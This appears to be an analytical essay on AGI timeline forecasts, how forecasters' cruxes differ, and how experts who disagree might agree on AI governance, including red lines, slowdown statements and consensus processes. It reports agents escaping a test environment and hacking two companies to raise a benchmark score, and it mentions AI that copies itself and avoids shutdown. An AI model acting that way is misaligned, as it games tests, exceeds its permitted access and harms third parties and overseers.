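The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes much earlier dates and explains how it reaches them. Its main milestone used to be the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for it, assuming that companies go as fast as they can:

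| Forecaster | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are only about two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Lifland thinks it much more likely that current methods are missing something important, and comparing only the medians would hardly show this difference.

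The simplest version of the group's model has three inputs. The first is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies today. The others are how quickly the extra speed doubles and how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, five months and 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. His overall median, which also draws on the full model, was six months earlier.

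Nobody knows today's uplift with any precision. Anthropic staff estimated it at 4 on average, while a study by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo's formula gives the autumn of 2027 with an uplift of 4 and the spring of 2030 with an uplift of 1.04.

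The full model can also use revenue or the length of the tasks AI can complete. Lifland and his colleagues were encouraged when all three methods gave similar dates. The methods may agree partly because the same people chose the inputs.

The group's dates have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before then. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November a report by METR persuaded the whole group that AI was already speeding up research much more than they had thought.

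Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal test scores for every model the company had built, including three better than any it had released. When they plotted the scores over time, the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

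In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, such a large effect had a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They call AI researchers superhuman if a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

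They tried several ways of extending the trends, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the others, because the model had given those runs a very low probability and the group couldn't establish why it had been wrong.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the public report. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. METR's estimate also covers only abilities that are easy to test, which excludes most of those that LeCun and Sutskever say AI lacks.

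Forecasters who accepted the report still drew different conclusions. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks people who changed their minds so suddenly should have taken the companies' earlier statements more seriously.

### Which questions separate the forecasters?

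Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes behind the different dates. Clara and David disagree about the capability crux, which is whether scaling current methods will be enough for AGI. Scaling could fall short in two ways. The gains might stop, for example because developers run out of good human text, which by one estimate will happen between 2026 and 2032. Or the gains might continue without ever producing general intelligence.

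The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. American factories took decades to become much more productive after they first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. METR's later study, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, suggests that AI no longer slows such programmers down.

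Researchers disagree about takeoff, meaning how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. An intelligence explosion might follow, unless slow experiments or a shortage of chips held it back. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 29% of researchers thought an argument for such an explosion was probably right, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it was probably wrong.

Sarma and colleagues then attach dates to four positions:

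| Position | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Scaling needs a few targeted inventions | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
| Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| AGI may come soon but will spread slowly | Economic change in the 2040s or later |

The cruxes are useful, but the dates are rough labels that Sarma and colleagues don't calculate from the beliefs that define each position. Sutskever, for example, doubts that scaling is enough, but his range of 5 to 20 years starts in about 2030. The review presents LeCun as a detailed critic of LLMs, but it also quotes him as saying in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade".

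A researcher can also expect an early date without expecting a fast takeoff. The review cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as expecting AI to improve gradually. He now sits on OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he said, speaking for himself, that he saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that view an outlier even among people who worry about AI.

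### Can forecasters argue their way to agreement?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether finding the cruxes of a disagreement about AI risk would reduce it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

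The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so their disagreement wasn't about whether it would exist this century.

One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. This average takes into account how likely each answer was.

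The study had only 22 participants, so it can't rule out better cruxes. Participants also had to find questions that would be answered within about seven years, while their main disagreement covered most of a century. They agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, such as through a large fall in population or very low well-being.

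### How should we combine the forecasts?

Averaging forecasts works best when people estimate the same thing and make different mistakes. If one forecaster is too impressed by test scores and another is too attached to an old theory, their errors may partly cancel out. Averaging a forecast of HLMI in 2042 with a forecast of an Automated Coder in 2027 makes no sense, because they describe different events.

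Even with a single definition, an average can hide two scenarios. The midpoint of Clara's and David's medians is 10 years. Averaging their probabilities for each year instead gives a combined median of about 7 years. This method is better because it keeps both the early and the late possibilities, but the single figure is still misleading. The median wait is about 3 years if current methods are enough and about 23 if AGI needs a new idea. A government that prepared for AGI in 7 years would probably be too late in the first case and far too early in the second.

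Anyone combining forecasts also has to know whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters each start with a 50% probability that current methods are enough, and each sees a result that is four times as likely if they are enough as if they are not. Both move to 80%. The combined estimate should stay at 80% if they saw the same result, but rise to 94% if they saw two independent results, because the odds become 16 to 1. Averaging the forecasts gives 80% in both cases, which is too low when the results are independent.

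The same applies to large surveys. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, then averaging n forecasts is as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,580 researchers and a correlation (r) of only 0.1, the effective number of independent forecasts is about 10. Adding thousands more researchers would hardly raise that number, because it can never exceed 1/r.

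Forecasters who expect AGI soon probably also share opinions, evidence and social ties. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast uplift was doubling was partly a deliberate compromise with the opinions of Lifland and another researcher he respects. Many of the forecasts that changed in November did so because of one METR report about one company. Mother Jones describes the people giving the most urgent warnings as a small world, in which Christiano, for example, is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra.

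People who expect AGI late also share evidence and habits. The surveys' low response rates could also bias a whole sample in one direction. Sarma and colleagues treat the move to earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in what they call independent methods: surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. The methods differ, but the people who use them see the same new AI systems and read many of the same forecasts.

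Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, so readers can't give more weight to forecasters with good records. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios instead of averaging all the dates. To make that easier, surveys could ask each person for the probability that current methods are enough to reach AGI, and for the median date if they are and if they aren't. Readers could then see whether a late forecast came from doubts about LLMs or from the belief that even a successful approach will take a long time.

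## Can experts who disagree about AI agree on how to govern it?

People who disagree about whether or when AGI will arrive can agree on many policies. They agree most easily on measures that produce information, such as incident reporting and independent testing, and least easily on measures that would slow or stop development. In November 2025, forecasters with opposite views published a list of policies they all supported. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies signed a statement about slowing AI down. Both groups reached agreement partly by postponing the hardest decisions.

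### Agreeing on action without agreeing on the facts

Two people can share a policy without sharing a forecast, as long as the policy makes sense under both forecasts. Suppose an AI disaster would do 1,000 units of damage. A law requiring companies to report incidents would cost 1 unit and prevent a tenth of the damage. A year-long pause would cost 50 units and prevent half of it. A measure is worth its cost if:

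probability of disaster × damage prevented > cost

Incident reporting is worthwhile if the probability is above 1/100, or 1%, and the pause is worthwhile if it is above 50/500, or 10%. Someone who puts the probability at 2% should therefore want only incident reporting, while someone who puts it at 20% should want both measures. On these figures, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, whose median was 0.12%, would reject both. They might still support reporting because it also helps with fraud and ordinary software failures.

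People can also agree about a danger but disagree about the remedy. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed about automated AI research, 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were still divided over whether to set a limit on it.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a timeline. Government expertise, forums for international talks and the capacity to test AI systems are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a completely different method. Other policies suit only some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI may be close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if the disruption will take years.

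Other measures depend on a view about the approach. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A threshold like this works best if danger grows with computing power. If Sutskever finds a way to learn from far less data, a dangerous system might fall below the threshold. If LeCun is right about LLMs, the threshold may mostly catch models that will never be very dangerous. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes three positions among researchers. Some support computing thresholds if governments design them well, others (including Hooker) consider them a poor measure of risk, and a third group would use them only alongside other measures.

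### Red lines and transparency

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, a red line meant a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. Scientists at an international meeting in Beijing had proposed one red line, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

In principle, a sceptic could accept this easily. Someone who thinks AI will never improve itself loses little by agreeing to stop if it does. But the interviewees' objections were mostly practical, and even supporters of red lines raised them:

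- **Specification.** "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. A score on a particular test is easy to measure but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion.
- **Verification.** A researcher at a frontier laboratory said it would be "a nightmare" to check that everyone was following the rules. Some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
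- **Timing.** A limit that comes too early could block useful work, and one that comes too late is useless. Another laboratory researcher said that AI might automate some research and it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

A former laboratory researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a reasonable argument for red lines, because a company can't easily argue its way around a simple rule.

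Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all the interviewees favoured transparency. In the main text, they count five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits, or "red lines", often without being asked about it directly. Both statements could be true, since someone can want transparency as well as red lines. But five of 25 interviewees is weak support for the paper's conclusion that researchers preferred transparency to red lines.

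The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research, more information for outsiders about the models companies use only internally, and meaningful human oversight. Transparency may appeal to both sides because each expects the information to support its view. It also postpones the argument, since governments would still have to decide whether, say, AI doing 60% of a company's research was too much. Somebody would also have to check that the reports were accurate.

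### What could rivals sign?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't say how large the risk was, when it might arise or what anyone should do about it.

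Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented the statement as the view of all experts and glossed over deep divisions. Experts disagree about whether AGI would be good or bad for people, and whether it will transform society at all. This criticism applies more to Guterres than to the signatories, who hadn't claimed to speak for the whole field. Still, a statement that gives no probability or date is easy to misread this way.

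Fisher and Severini think the disagreement about whether AI will transform society is mainly about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technology will keep accelerating or level off. On the last question, Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Technical knowledge, such as how neural networks work, doesn't answer these questions, so Fisher and Severini want a wider range of experts in the debate. They also point out that most policy discussions are about nearer-term and more technical matters, such as monitoring incidents and evaluating models, which may be why experts agree more easily there.

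Specific demands cost signatures. A 2023 letter calling for a pause won over Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, but no head of an AI company except Elon Musk, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The text doesn't define "broad". The ban might never end if 90% of researchers had to agree, but a threshold of 60% could let it end while a large minority still expected a disaster.

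"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of July 2026, was more modest. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi says the statement won wide support because the drafters separated preparing to act from acting, wrote about "pacing" instead of a pause, and didn't spell out the worst dangers.

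People could therefore sign for very different reasons. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thinks people have to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another OpenAI signatory opposes stopping.

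Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" is vague. It could refer to AI agents that break into other companies' computers or to machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agrees but thinks the drafters were right to leave it vague.

The vagueness led to an overstated report. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development, a stronger claim than the carefully limited text made. The same thing had happened with Guterres in 2023.

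### What opposing forecasters agreed on

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within a decade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They expect people to remain better than the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years.

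Members of both groups attended a two-day workshop in July 2025. The participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't. The two groups then wrote a joint essay with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on several policies:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models both during and after training.
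- Governments should build their own technical expertise, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
- Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers should not rely on alignment as their only defence. They also need controls that work on a misaligned system.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, so information about new capabilities and safety incidents has to reach the public quickly.

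The two groups don't always agree for the same reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo's group agrees for weaker systems but expects these controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both can support the same research today, but they would probably disagree about releasing a superhuman system that nobody could show was aligned.

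The list doesn't include a pause or a limit on computing power. Everyone in both groups also thought that "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything as well as the best people, would probably not arrive before 2029, and this shared forecast made agreement easier. Lifland's median was 2035. A year later, his group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The policies still make sense under the new forecast, but someone who expects to have so much less time may no longer think they are enough.

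Agreeing on policies also hasn't brought the two groups' beliefs together. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

### The dispute over pace

The argument about slowing down became urgent on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training, and Altman later said companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

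"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

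Even those who want a slowdown seldom offer to slow down alone, and the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's title helps to explain why. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, depending on what its only competitor does:

| | Competitor slows down | Competitor continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

In both columns, the company does better by continuing, and its competitor faces the same choice. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. An agreement to slow down would need penalties, because each company would have a reason to break it.

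Now suppose the company believes that racing ahead alone could cause a disaster that would hurt it too. The 4 might fall to 2.5. Slowing down is then the best choice if the competitor also slows down, and the companies mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. The kind of agreement they need therefore depends partly on the technical question of how dangerous the next models are.

LeCun is skeptical of LLMs and of the risk of extinction, so he has little reason to support a slowdown. But he did agree to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier and much broader joint statement on AI safety that leaders of AI laboratories also supported.

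### Is it belief or business?

The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some company heads who warn about AI of wanting rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the result a "cartel". A coordinated slowdown could have a similar effect, because the companies that were ahead when it began would probably stay ahead. Meta, whose language models had fallen behind, would have more to lose from a slowdown than OpenAI or Anthropic.

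But commercial position doesn't explain everything. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier" although he works for Zuckerberg. Their views may be compatible, since Zhao asked for the ability to slow down and Zuckerberg doubted the need to use it.

Employees' support also varied between companies. An early count that thezvi quotes found signatures from 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so the company probably attracts people who already worry about AI. Its staff also had less reason to hesitate, because Amodei signed.

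A company's beliefs and interests often favour the same policy. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic didn't sign an earlier letter about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned instead that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American companies, and that criminals might use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Distillation could help dangerous groups, but it also helps Anthropic's competitors, so his position doesn't show which concern matters more to him.

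A person's technical views don't fully predict their politics either. Paul Christiano had long expected gradual progress and thought developers would make AI safe. In September 2026, he warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Commercial competition explains quite well why no company wants to slow down alone, but it is less useful for explaining which people within a company want everyone to slow down together.

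### A standing process for building consensus

The 2025 International AI Safety Report summarizes the evidence on AI risks for governments. Bengio led 96 experts in writing it, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts dealt with some disagreements by agreeing on the question and leaving the answer open. For example, they reported wide agreement that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk the models add to what is already possible, but they didn't claim that experts agreed on how large this risk was.

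Bommasani considers this the best available summary of evidence for AI policy. But it mainly reports existing agreement, and he wants a process that produces more. He thinks NeurIPS should run it, since researchers in the field trust the conference and more than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which works roughly as follows:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors with a balance of subjects, regions and institutions.
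2. Three working groups discuss the evidence until they reach a reasoned agreement. They don't vote.
3. If they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms linked to probability ranges, and may set out competing interpretations.
4. Outside experts review the drafts several times.
5. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto a change that misrepresents the science.

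Bommasani suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. The first topics could be which safety tests are valid and which thresholds a law should use. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires some developers to use evaluation methods that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on which methods do.

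One danger is capture by industry. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers and help lead it. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. This seems optimistic, because a company could gain far more from a decision about which tests it has to pass than from getting a paper accepted. The companies also hold much of the best evidence and could choose what to share.

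Another danger is false consensus. Critics of the IPCC say that its authors concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and may play down extreme possibilities. Bommasani accepts this criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. A consensus figure at the midpoint, about 10%, would have misrepresented both groups.

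A consensus may also arrive too late. The IPCC has published six main assessments in 37 years. A working group at NeurIPS could report every year, but models can improve a great deal in less than a year, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided by saying that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. The comparison is limited because climate scientists could start from well-established physics, while AI researchers may not even share standards of evidence. The inconsistent decisions in NeurIPS's reviewing experiments suggest how hard agreement could be. Months of discussion would probably help people agree more often, but they may still agree little on the most important questions.

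The surveys are the most promising first step. They are inexpensive, and they can't create a false consensus if NeurIPS publishes the full range of answers. They could also correct researchers' mistakes about what their colleagues think. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, for example, respondents overestimated support for scaling.

### Planning for several futures

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments shouldn't base restrictions on estimates of that risk. A forecaster can draw on similar past events, a tested theory or personal judgement. Astronomers forecasting asteroid impacts have records of past impacts and a good theory of how asteroids move. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no comparable theory, and nobody can check whose judgement is best. Narayanan and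 Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

They are right that the estimates are unreliable, but the danger could still be large, and a government that does nothing is also making a judgement about the risk. Their argument better supports looking for policies that work in several scenarios, which Sarma and colleagues also recommend.

Sarma and colleagues would match each policy to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs can respond to changes in employment and wages. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

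Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for reconsidering a plan. If AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or did more than half of AI research, governments would have to revise any plan that assumed a long timeline. They don't want these triggers to set off automatic responses, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what a milestone will mean. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these events.

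This answers the interviewees' worry about rigid limits, but a promise to reconsider doesn't bind anyone. The same people would have the same argument later, with less time and more money at stake. They might not even agree that a trigger had been reached, since estimates of how much AI speeds up coding already differ widely. A trigger would be more useful if governments and companies decided beforehand who would measure the speedup, how long the review would last and what companies couldn't do until it ended. For example, a company might have to wait for the result before giving a new model more control over the company's research.

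The response also has to be ready when the trigger comes. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration, so a government can't wait for mass unemployment before it starts work on them. The tools for checking that rival companies and countries have slowed down would probably take years too. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarises another RAND paper, which similarly argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows which strategy will be best. This is also the best argument for "Pacing the Frontier", and people can accept it without believing that a slowdown is necessary today.

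Preparation also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups, make it harder to release open models and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. They admit that if AGI arrives within the next few years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. Policies that nearly everyone can accept may therefore be too weak in the scenario that worries people most. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher next year can reasonably support all of these policies and still call for much more.
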